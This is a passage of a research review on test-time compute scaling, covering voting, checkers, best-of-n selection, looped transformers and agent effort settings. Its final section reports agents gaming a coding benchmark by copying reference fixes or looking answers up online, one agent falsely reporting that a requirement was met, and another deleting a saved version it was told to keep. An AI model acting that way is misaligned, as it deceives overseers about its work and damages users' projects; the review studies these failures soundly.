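The pattern also appeared in real answers from GPT-3.5. On 500 claims from AVERITEC, a fact-checking benchmark with four possible verdicts, voting accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. With four options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if it is the most common. On one hard claim, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a vote over many calls would almost always be wrong.

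Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on many questions falls. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 votes on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. These percentages count losses of any size equally, whether a question fell from 3% to zero or lost 47 points, the largest drop. The average still rose because a smaller number of questions gained a lot.

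Those two models do not produce long reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compares Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, which makes it harder for the right answer to win the vote. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also reduced the average share of problems that a model got right less than half the time, from 36.9% to 13.6%.

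In one study, going from one answer to eight on MATH-500 raised accuracy by 1.1 points for four reasoning models and by 3.5 points for four other models. The reasoning models gained less because they started closer to 100%. In both groups, the gain was about a quarter of the possible improvement.

More computation can also go into deciding when to override the majority vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts the correct answers gained and lost by overriding. When programs checked the answers, the number of correct answers lost depended on how much agreement among the votes was enough to prevent an override, even when the gains in accuracy were similar.

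Choosing which answers to count in a vote can save computation even if it doesn't improve accuracy. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's prediction of the next token kept changing until its late layers. They used this measure to abandon unpromising answers early, and matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary voting with about half the computation.

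### A saturation model that rules out decline

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, proposed a formula for predicting when further answers stop being worthwhile. If F_max is the best performance the model can reach and p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, performance after N attempts is

F(N) = F_max × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The next attempt adds F_max × p × (1 − p)^N. The plateau begins at N*, the first N at which this gain is no larger than a chosen threshold ε:

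N* = ⌈ln(ε/(F_max × p)) / ln(1 − p)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With F_max = 0.9, p = 0.2 and a threshold of one percentage point, N* is 13.

This is the coverage formula multiplied by a constant, so it cannot fall. Wang and colleagues also apply it to repeated revision by assuming that a language model never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This assumption sets l, the rate at which right answers are lost, to zero in the recurrence from the first section. Their formula can therefore estimate where gains become small, but a good fit is not evidence that there are no losses.

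Their own results show why the choice of measure matters. They tested two small reasoning models, and these are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter one on GPQA. The last row is calculated for random guessing among four options.

| Percentage of questions | 4 answers | 8 answers | 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote is right | 39.4 | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| Coverage | 71.7 | 85.4 | 96.5 |
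| Coverage from blind guessing | 68.4 | 90.0 | 99.99 |

Voting accuracy is flat from four answers onwards, while coverage rises by almost 25 points. Most of that rise is weak evidence of the model's ability, since blind guessing gives higher coverage at 8 and 32 answers. Guessing has this advantage because it spreads answers evenly, while a model can repeat the same wrong one.

Wang and colleagues tested the formula on MATH-500 by predicting how many answers each problem needed before performance levelled off. With independent sampling, the predicted and observed numbers correlated at 0.77 and 0.80 for the two models. These correlations support the formula less strongly than they appear to, because the researchers estimated p for each test problem from up to 32 answers to that same problem.

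The test on repeated revision has a more serious flaw. For a problem that the model first solves in round k, the paper's appendix estimates p, the probability of success, as k/32. A problem solved in the first round would get a probability of 1/32, and one solved only in the last round would get 1. The standard estimate is 1/k, which ranks the problems in the opposite order. If the calculations used the printed formula, the predictions for revision mean little.

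### Checkers that accept some wrong answers

Instead of voting, software can keep drawing answers until one passes a check. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and the checker passes all of those and 10% of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of producing a right answer that passes and an 8% chance of producing a wrong one that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
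|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 34.4% | 13.8% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 57.6% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 68.8% | 27.5% | 3.7% |
| No limit | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0% |

Accuracy levels off at 71% because 20 of every 28 accepted answers are right, and more attempts cannot change that ratio. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the general case. If p is the share of answers that are right, α the share of wrong answers that pass and β the share of right answers that fail, the ceiling is

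p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

A checker that also rejected half the right answers would lower the ceiling in the example to 56%. If the checker never accepted a wrong answer, the ceiling would be 100% even with those rejections, because the model could keep trying.

More attempts do not lower accuracy in this example, but they can lower the system's value if wrong answers do damage. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an accepted wrong answer is worth −c, and no answer is worth zero. If all problems are alike, as they are here, more attempts always help when c is below 2.5 and always hurt when it is above 2.5. An intermediate number of attempts can be best only if the problems differ.

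Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a mixture in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They drew 200 programs per task, with the original tests as the checker, and used a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were really correct. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. Later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to contain a bug the original tests had missed.

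When the penalty for a buggy program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with no penalty for computation. Beyond the best limit, the penalty for buggy programs lowers the models' scores. Without that penalty, the score is ordinary accuracy, which cannot fall with more attempts because the software tries again only if every earlier attempt has failed.

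Stroebl and colleagues also found that a larger share of weaker models' passing programs had bugs. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models would be less accurate than GPT-4o was with one. The size of these effects depends on the tests and the model. As the number of attempts grew, the share of passing programs with bugs rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

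*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency in mathematics. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, they found more wrong ones among problems that had needed more attempts before one was accepted. This could occur even if the checker's error rate were fixed, because a hard problem produces many more wrong answers that the checker could mistakenly accept.

### Choosing the answer with the highest score

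Best-of-n selection draws n answers, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict how good an answer is. If the scores are flawed, accuracy can fall.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right and score 7 out of 10. Another 39% are wrong and score 5. The last 1% are wrong but have some feature that the reward model overrates, so they score 10. If the software draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score, it returns a right answer only when at least one of the n is right and none is overrated. The probability of this is 0.99^n − 0.39^n.

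| Answers drawn | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 93.7% | 85.1% | 52.6% | 7.6% |

At first, extra answers help because they make it more likely that at least one is right. Later, they mostly increase the chance of including a rare answer that the reward model scores too highly. A pass-or-fail checker that stops at the first pass avoids this problem because it doesn't keep searching for a higher score. As with voting, the individual answers don't get worse as more are drawn.

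Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured a decline of this kind with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BBH-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. These falls are too large to be due to chance, since the 95% margins of error were at most 1.2 points, although measuring from the peak exaggerates them somewhat.

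To counter this, they lowered the scores of unusual answers. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers to GSM8K training questions. This network made larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from each answer's score. Peak accuracy on GSM8K rose to 82.6%, and accuracy with 512 answers was 81.1%.

On BBH-Hard, accuracy with the corrected score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Choosing the most typical answer without the reward model did better, peaking at 22.9% and ending at 22.1%. This rule kept accuracy almost flat on the same sets of answers, so the remaining decline came from the reward model's scores.

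Other reward models can fail in similar ways. *RoBoN* (2025) reports that ordinary best-of-n selection lost accuracy on MATH500 and MinervaMath at larger n, probably for the same reason. Drawing the answers from four different models reduced the loss but did not remove it.

Many best-of-n curves flatten early. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studied 185 sets of scored answers, and the median curve came within 3.1 points of its highest value by the tenth answer. Finding the best n for a particular system takes far more data than drawing its curve, because picking n after seeing the whole curve requires error bars that hold at every n simultaneously. For 100 questions with up to 64 answers each, 6,400 answers are enough to draw an unbiased curve, but a standard method would need 192,000 to estimate the whole curve to within 3.1 points with 95% confidence. The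 paper's own method, which compares pairs of independent runs on the same question, needed 79,133.

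## Running a looped model for more steps than it was trained on

In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer has its own weights and runs once. A looped transformer instead repeats one block of layers:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x)

Here x is the problem, h(t) is the model's internal state after t passes, and f is the block, whose weights stay the same regardless of the number of passes.

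Varying the number of passes isolates the effect of extra computation better than the methods in the earlier sections. It adds no words such as "Wait" to the text, and because the experimenter sets the number, attempts that start badly can't end up with more computation than the others. Most of the small puzzle models below make no random choices once trained, and the experimenter can read the answer after each pass without affecting the next. In such a model, if a right answer turns wrong between passes 20 and 40, the extra passes caused the change.

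Researchers knew about such losses before reasoning models existed. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that recurrent networks, which also repeat one computation, could train on small problems and then solve larger ones by running for more iterations. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found that still more iterations could turn a right answer into a wrong one, which they called "overthinking" (recounted in Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*). Throughout this line of work, the term means a decline in performance.

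### Why the useful number of loops has two limits

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one task mathematically. The model receives a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines joining some of them, and must decide for every pair of vertices whether a route connects them.

The input is a matrix P that describes one step of a random walk. On a simple path, a walker at an inner vertex stays put with probability 1/2 and moves to each neighbour with probability 1/4. The m-th power of P gives the probabilities after m steps. After enough steps, the walker is equally likely to be anywhere in its connected part of the graph, and it can never reach another part.

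In each loop the block multiplies its state by itself three times, so the walk grows from 1 step to 3, 9, 27 and so on. After t loops the state is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

H_t is a matrix with one entry for each pair of vertices. P^(3^t) is the walk after 3^t steps, and every entry of the matrix E is 1/N, where N is the number of vertices. Everything the block has learned is summarised by a single number, γ. If γ is exactly 1, the two E terms cancel and the model computes the walk perfectly. If γ is below 1, the second term shrinks with every loop and H_t drifts towards E, in which every vertex is equally close to every other. The model classifies two vertices as connected when their entry in H_t, scaled by the two vertices' diagonal entries, exceeds a threshold. As H_t approaches E, pairs with no route between them also exceed that threshold.

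Training pushes γ slightly below 1 because the walk has not quite finished spreading when the model must answer. Let δ be the squared error that remains after the K loops used in training, κ the number of separate parts minus one, and q the value of γ^((3^K − 1)/2), which is how much of the second term survives. (For a varied training set, δ and κ are averages.) The total squared error is then

κ(1 − q)² + δq²

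This is smallest at q = κ/(κ + δ), so shrinking the second term a little reduces the error at K loops. But the exponent of γ roughly triples with each loop after K.

Yang and colleagues trained a block with three loops on graphs made of eight separate four-vertex paths, then tested it on two separate 16-vertex paths. With six loops, it classified every pair of vertices correctly. It missed connections when run for fewer loops and predicted false ones when run for more.

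For these training graphs, the ideal γ works out at 0.999983. The table puts that value into the formula, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Loops | Steps of the walk | Score for the two ends of one path | Score for vertices on different paths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 0.09 | 0.00 | Misses connections |
| 5 | 243 | 0.68 | 0.00 | All correct |
| 6 | 729 | 1.00 | 0.00 | All correct |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.00 | 0.25 | All correct |
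| 11 | 177,147 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Invents connections |
| 12 | 531,441 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Invents connections |

In this calculation, the block works with any number of loops from five to ten, not only six. The exact limits depend on the threshold and on how close the trained γ is to the ideal value.

The lower limit on the number of loops depends on the test graph. Information must cross the largest connected part, which takes more loops if that part is long or poorly connected. The upper limit, the point at which accumulated shrinkage makes separate parts look joined, depends mainly on training. Training with more loops leaves a smaller δ, which brings γ closer to 1 and raises the upper limit. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern on random graphs with 128 vertices. Accuracy rose and then fell as they added loops, and blocks trained with four loops had a wider useful range than blocks trained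 with two.

Training with more loops does not always work better in practice. Given the same training compute and starting point, blocks trained with up to four loops reached the ideal γ, while those trained with six or eight had barely begun to learn.

The theory gives a reason why the rates of gain and loss in the first section would change between iterations. Early loops find missing connections without adding false ones, while late loops add false connections without finding missing ones. The proof applies to a simplified block that lacks several standard parts of a transformer, and it assumes idealised training. It therefore shows that this pattern can arise from ordinary training, but not that it occurs in every looped model.

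### Sudoku solutions that a model finds and then loses

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM; Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) is a looped network with about 7 million parameters that solves grid puzzles. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a TRM on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, and counted a puzzle as solved only if all 81 cells were right. They measured depth as the number of layers executed, with 26 layers per update of the model's main state.

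TRM's accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% at 1,872. The cell counts in the paper imply more than 20,000 puzzles, too many for chance to explain the 4-point fall. Over the second half of the run, TRM made an average of 77 changes per puzzle to its predictions for initially empty cells, and it ended with slightly more wrong cells than at the halfway point.

Li and colleagues then tracked individual solutions. Within five updates of solving a puzzle, TRM's state was changing by only 3% per update, but the change then rose back to 10%. The model began to lose solutions after nine updates, and after 36 it had lost 19.7% of those tracked. Average accuracy fell by much less, so TRM must also have been solving other puzzles or solving some of the lost ones again.

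Their modified model, InfiLoop, reached 90.9% at 1,872 layers and kept every tracked solution for all 36 updates. (The tracked puzzles were those that both models solved in the first half of the run.)

Whether TRM in general declines with depth is less clear. Later in the same paper, Li and colleagues report 83.65% for TRM at 24,960 layers, more than 20 points above the supposed peak. They retrained TRM for the later comparison, so the two results may come from different trained copies, but the paper does not explain the difference.

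Other tests of TRM found large gains. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran a TRM with a normal budget of 16 steps for 512 steps on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles. The share it had solved at some point rose from 59.2% to 87.5%. Like coverage, this measure cannot fall, but here it also equals the final accuracy. Of the 875 puzzles the model solved, 859 stayed solved throughout, and the other 16 were lost but recovered by step 512. Two other trained copies also improved, from 74.4% to 91.9% and from 52.1% to 72.6%. In the first two of the three copies, most failures at 16 steps were therefore unfinished computations.

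Differences between training runs could explain why one trained copy of a looped model keeps its solutions and another loses them. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that on binary addition, some separately trained copies of the same model worked on inputs far longer than those in training, while others collapsed just beyond the training lengths. Results from one trained copy are therefore weak evidence about the architecture.

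The effect of extra steps also depends on the task and the rule for choosing an answer. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, trained three TRMs for each of six kinds of puzzle and ran them for up to 6,400 steps. In one condition, the software returned the answer with the highest halting score, the model's signal that it has finished. In the other, a program checked answers against the puzzle's rules and selected a valid one if the model had produced one at any step. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five of the puzzles.

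| Puzzle | Normal depth | Up to 6,400 steps, model's score chooses | Up to 6,400 steps, rule checker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| Maze-Hard | 91.6 | 85.1 | 91.6 |
| Nurikabe | 83.8 | 80.9 | 84.9 |
| Tapa | 72.8 | 67.7 | 75.4 |
| Heyawake | 86.4 | 84.3 | 87.8 |

On Sudoku, the extra depth removed most of the errors. On Maze-Hard, where the task is to find the shortest route through a 30-by-30 maze, it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, far more than the variation between the three copies. The last column shows that the model still produced a valid route for 91.6% of the mazes, but a wrong route sometimes had a higher halting score. The previous section describes the same failure in software that picks the highest-scoring of many answers. Extra depth produced no new solutions on the mazes, so with a better selection rule, accuracy would level off instead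 of falling. Accuracy also fell on the other three puzzles, but by less relative to the variation between copies.

### Changing what passes from one loop to the next

In TRM, the output of each update completely replaces the previous state. Li and colleagues call this the carry-last rule. If z(t) is the new output, the rule is simply h(t) = z(t), so one bad update can overwrite everything the model had worked out. InfiLoop moves only part of the way towards each new output:

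h(t) = h(t−1) + η(t) × [z(t) − h(t−1)]

The step size η(t) lies between 0 and 1. (Li and colleagues write it as γ, but it has nothing to do with the γ of the connectivity theory.) At 0 the model ignores the new output, and at 1 it follows the carry-last rule. The model computes the step size from a learned weight e(t) for the new output and a running total D of the weights of earlier outputs:

η(t) = e(t) / [βD(t−1) + e(t)]

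D(t) = βD(t−1) + e(t)

The model also learns a constant β, about 0.44 after training, which makes older outputs count for less. If every output had a weight of 1, D would settle at about 1.79 and the step size at 0.56. A new output with weight 0.25 would then get a step size of 0.24, and one with weight 10 would get 0.93. The model needs to store only D and the weighted sum of past outputs, so its memory use does not grow with the number of loops.

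The learned weights tracked whether the board was correct, although the model gets no information about this while it runs. The step size averaged about 0.40 during the search, jumped to 0.91 on the update that completed the puzzle, and returned to 0.56 within six updates. A step size of 0.56 would still let the model abandon its solution if the new outputs disagreed with it. The state hardly moved after that point, so the new outputs must have stayed close to the solution.

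Much of the improvement comes from averaging the outputs rather than from weighting them differently. Li and colleagues trained a version that gave every output the same weight, and it solved 84.1% of the puzzles at 1,872 layers, compared with 90.9% for the full model. When they set β to zero in the trained InfiLoop, which restores the carry-last rule, accuracy fell to 1.5%. That result is weak evidence about carry-last models in general, because InfiLoop's layers were trained to work with averaged states.

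InfiLoop keeps improving beyond 20,000 layers, but very slowly. Its accuracy was 90.9% at 1,872 layers, 92.4% at 3,744 and 92.74% at 24,960. The last increase in layers multiplied the computation by almost seven and raised accuracy by about a third of a point. With the new rule, accuracy no longer declines, but returns diminish strongly. If changes of less than half a point were treated as no change, the end of the curve would count as a plateau.

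A simpler fix worked on a task where the state has to keep changing. In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) trained looped models on Rule 30, which updates each cell in a row of black and white cells based on that cell and its two neighbours. The rule is chaotic, so a small mistake soon spoils the whole row. Each loop is supposed to perform one update, so the right answer is known at every depth.

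The plain model adds a change Δ(x) to its state x in each loop. After training on 1 to 12 loops, it failed between 18 and 31 loops in all five training runs. Kavuncu and Hafez then multiplied the old state by 0.9 before adding the change, making the new state 0.9x + Δ(x). This alone raised the share of completely correct rows at 60 loops from zero to 99.56%.

Decay helps because it shrinks old errors. A small disturbance took 39 loops to halve in the plain model and six in the model with decay. Five other designs with some form of decay also worked at 60 loops in every run, but another, which combined decay with a learned gate on each update, succeeded in only two runs out of five.

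### Training a model to keep its answers

A model may also lose answers because nothing in its training required it to keep them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated machines that change internal state as they read a sequence of symbols. The looped model receives the machine's rules and 32 symbols, and must give the machine's final state and output. It works out one position per loop, so the answer for the last symbol appears at loop 32.

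When training rewarded only the last answer at the last loop, the model's accuracy fell from 100% at loop 32 to 60.8% at loop 33 and 22.3% at loop 64. Zhou and colleagues then changed only which answer they checked in each training example, picking one position at random instead of always using the last. With this change, the model's accuracy at loop 64 was 99.8%.

The change works because it trains the model to preserve an answer after computing it, which the original training never required. The model computes the answer for the tenth symbol at loop 10, but training may check that answer at loop 32, so the model has to preserve it for 22 loops. Both models were perfect at loop 32, so a test at the trained depth could not have shown the difference between them.

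These experiments also bear on the fix that Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2022, which fed the problem back into the network at each iteration and changed the training method. Training scored the network at a random depth and, when adjusting the weights, ignored the loops before a random starting point. Zhou and colleagues adapted this training method and tested random-depth scoring with and without ignoring the earlier loops. When all loops counted in the adjustment, accuracy was still 97.9% at loop 64. When the earlier loops were ignored, two of three models failed to learn the task, and the third fell from 100% to 26.6% accuracy by loop 96. Zhou and colleagues used a different architecture from the 2022 one, so this result does not refute the original method.

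In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to follow chains of facts, such as naming the spouse of the performer of a song. Extra loops let the models follow longer chains than any in training. A model trained with eight loops on chains of up to 12 links could follow chains of up to 19. But as the loops continued, the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the top wrong answer peaked and then shrank for every chain length, even though the problem was fed back in. Varying the number of loops during training slowed this decline but did not stop it.

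### Language models with loops

The Ouro language models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, pass each token through their whole stack of layers several times. Their developers trained them with up to four loops and then ran them for as many as eight. The table below shows the accuracy, in percent, that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports for the base models and for the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning.

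| Model and benchmark | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops | 6 loops | 7 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B base, MMLU | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| 2.6B base, HellaSwag | 79.1 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.5 |

Between four and eight loops, the larger Thinking model's score fell by 37 points on OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level science and mathematics problems. The base model of the same size lost about 2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and none on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

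One likely reason for the difference is the length of the answers. If the extra loops caused a fatal mistake in one token out of every 10,000, only 0.01% of one-token answers would contain one, but about 39% of 5,000-token answers would. In long answers, the effect of the number of loops is also harder to isolate, because changing it changes the text that the model writes and then reads back. The scores in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* do not separate wrong reasoning from answers that never reach a conclusion.

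A second set of experiments produced a plateau. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, You, Fu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an ordinary language model, and trained looped versions of it in two styles. One followed Ouro, and the other followed Huginn, an earlier looped language model that repeats only its middle layers. The researchers trained a separate model for each number of loops, so none ran beyond its trained depth.

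Averaged over ten benchmarks, the version without loops scored 37.7%. The Ouro-style models scored 37.3% with two passes and 36.4% with four, and the Huginn-style models scored 38.2% with three and 38.4% with seven. Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point as depth increased, although the deepest models used almost four times as much computation per token as the version without loops.

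That flat average combines many small changes in both directions. You et al. compared how well each model predicted the next token after its first pass and after its last. In the two-pass Ouro-style model, predictions got worse for 21.7% of tokens, hardly changed for 52.3% and improved for 26%. In the three-pass Huginn-style model, they got worse for 15.9% and improved for about half. A prediction counted as worse if the probability of the right token fell by as little as about 0.1% of its earlier value. Such a small drop need not change the answer, so these tokens are not lost problems in the sense used earlier.

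The researchers then built a model that decides after each pass whether a token needs another. With up to eight passes, it averaged 42.5% and used 2.4 times the computation of the version without loops. With up to four passes, it scored 40.9%, while a version that always made all four scored 40.3% and used 2.7 times as much computation. Stopping early mainly reduced computation. Most of the gain over the other looped designs at four passes came from other changes, such as feeding each token back in on every pass.

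Accuracy can in principle also decline within the trained range. *dLoop* (2026) describes a language model trained with zero to three extra loops. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.15% with two extra loops to 78.17% with three, but a one-point difference on 1,319 problems is well within sampling error.

### How far the small systems inform large language models

Most of the clearest results come from networks with a few million parameters or fewer, trained on a single kind of puzzle, so their numbers do not transfer to large models. For example, we can't use a TRM's loss of a fifth of its Sudoku solutions to estimate how often a large model abandons a right answer in its chain of thought.

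The mechanisms that make looped models fail beyond their trained depth may partly apply to reasoning models. In both, later computation builds on earlier results, so mistakes can accumulate. But a carry-last model has only its newest state to work from, while a reasoning model can reread all its earlier text, which ought to make a chain of thought harder to corrupt. Kavuncu and Hafez have some evidence that access to earlier work is not enough. One of their models had access to its states from every earlier loop and still failed within three loops of its trained depth. It did better with access to only the most recent state.

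Extra computation alone can make a model lose right answers. When a language model gets worse under budget forcing, the cause may be the strange text created by several "Wait"s, but TRM and the models of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues received no such text and still lost right answers. This loss is not inevitable, since a decay of 0.9 or a different choice of which answers to check in training removed most of it over the depths tested.

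The comparison is closest for language models that software forces to continue past their usual stopping point, because this also goes beyond their training. It is weaker for reasoning models trained to think for a long time. The models in You et al. are a better comparison for those because they were trained at every depth they used, and their accuracy stayed roughly level.

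## Raising the effort setting of frontier models and agents

Most users of a commercial model can change its effort setting, but they cannot add loops to it or block its stop marker. Many use the model as an agent, which works on a task over many turns by running commands, reading the output and deciding what to do next.

### What an effort setting controls

Anthropic's effort setting applies to every token a Claude model writes, including tool calls, so it has an effect even when thinking is off. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that at higher effort, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and gets further through a task before checking in with the user. At lower effort, it tends to ask for missing information instead of using tokens to find it. Two runs of the same task at different settings can therefore differ in their plans as well as their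 length.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes different ways developers create effort levels. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions, while the training of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, penalised attempts that went over a token budget. Such training rewards shorter work at lower settings, but it doesn't guarantee that a higher setting will do at least as well on every task. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol run at medium effort by default, while most other Claude models default to high. Plotting performance against the names of the levels can't show diminishing returns per unit of compute, because the increase in compute from low to medium may be much smaller than the increase from high to extra high (usually written "xhigh").

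*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested the effort setting on seven open models from one hosting provider and found that it did not reliably change how much the models computed.

### Eight models on four benchmarks

Sun and colleagues tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Claude Sonnet 5 and four open models. At each effort setting, each model answered the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME ten times and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond four times. The models also worked as agents, once per task and setting, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which require changes to real software projects. The researchers left out the "max" setting for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of its price.

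On the AIME, seven of the eight models scored best at their highest setting. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.3% at low to 97.3% at xhigh, while GPT-5.6-sol, which had little room to improve, rose from 96.7% to 99.7% between the same settings. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 97.3% at high to 95.3% at max. The Terminal-Bench results, in percent, are more varied.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
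|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 | – |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | 71.9 | – | 71.9 |
| Inkling | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | – | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | – | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2 | – | 64.0 | – | 69.7 |

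The score increases for GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 from low to xhigh effort are too large to be chance. Inkling scored higher with reasoning off (42.7%) than at any setting in the table. GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3 scored lower at their highest setting than at their second-highest.

### Whether higher effort loses tasks

At xhigh effort, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. Chance could easily produce a split of eight to five (p = 0.58 in McNemar's test, the paired test described earlier). The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −11 to +5 percentage points, so the result establishes neither a decline nor a plateau.

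Kimi K3 lost more, going from 72 tasks solved at high effort to 65 at max. Taken alone, this drop would be statistically significant only if the model solved at most one task at max that it had failed at high. Even then, it would be one of many comparisons between settings, some of which could reach significance by chance.

Sun and colleagues point out that a higher effort setting often fails on tasks that a lower one solved, even when it solves more tasks overall. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed at least one task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. On GPQA Diamond, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium than at low, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. But it also failed all four attempts at medium on five questions it had solved at low.

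Chance alone would produce some losses of this kind. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, at either setting. It then has a 76% chance of solving the task at least once in four attempts at the lower setting, and a 24% chance of failing all four at the higher one. The task counts as lost if both happen, which has a probability of 18%. Twenty such tasks would produce three or four losses on average, and just as many gains, even though effort has no effect.

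Sun and colleagues checked whether losses at higher effort exceeded chance by analysing published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each setting. Every model lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh (p = 0.36), while GLM-5.2 gained 18 and lost eight between high and max. The researchers conclude that models lost tasks at rates comparable to chance.

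The data don't show that higher effort reduces a model's chance of solving any particular task. A single run at the highest setting may fail on some tasks that a lower setting would have solved, but a second run at the lower setting would carry a similar risk.

A few runs do show how extra work can cause a failure. In one Terminal-Bench task, which requires removing secrets from a software project, GLM-5.2 passed at its lower setting. At maximum effort it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a saved version that the task required it to keep. In another task, GPT-5.6-sol passed at low effort. At its highest setting, it reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the grader found that it did not.

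Agents reliably checked more at higher effort, but they did not always check the right thing. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the steps in samples of the agents' runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models verified more at their highest setting than at their lowest, both on tasks they solved at both settings and on tasks they failed at both. The extra verification cannot have changed the result in either group.

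### A curve that rises because agents find the answer

Extra effort can also raise a score without the agent solving more problems itself. Each SWE-Bench Pro task comes from a change that a project's programmers have already made, and the original benchmark leaves the project's history on the test machine. An agent that searches the history can find and copy the programmers' solution, called the reference fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the reference fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

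Sun and colleagues therefore ran the same tasks in a corrected environment, which removed the history and blocked most of the internet. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to look up the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but these attempts failed. Its score had risen from 61.4% at low to 77.3% at xhigh in the original environment, but was 59.1% at both settings in the corrected one.

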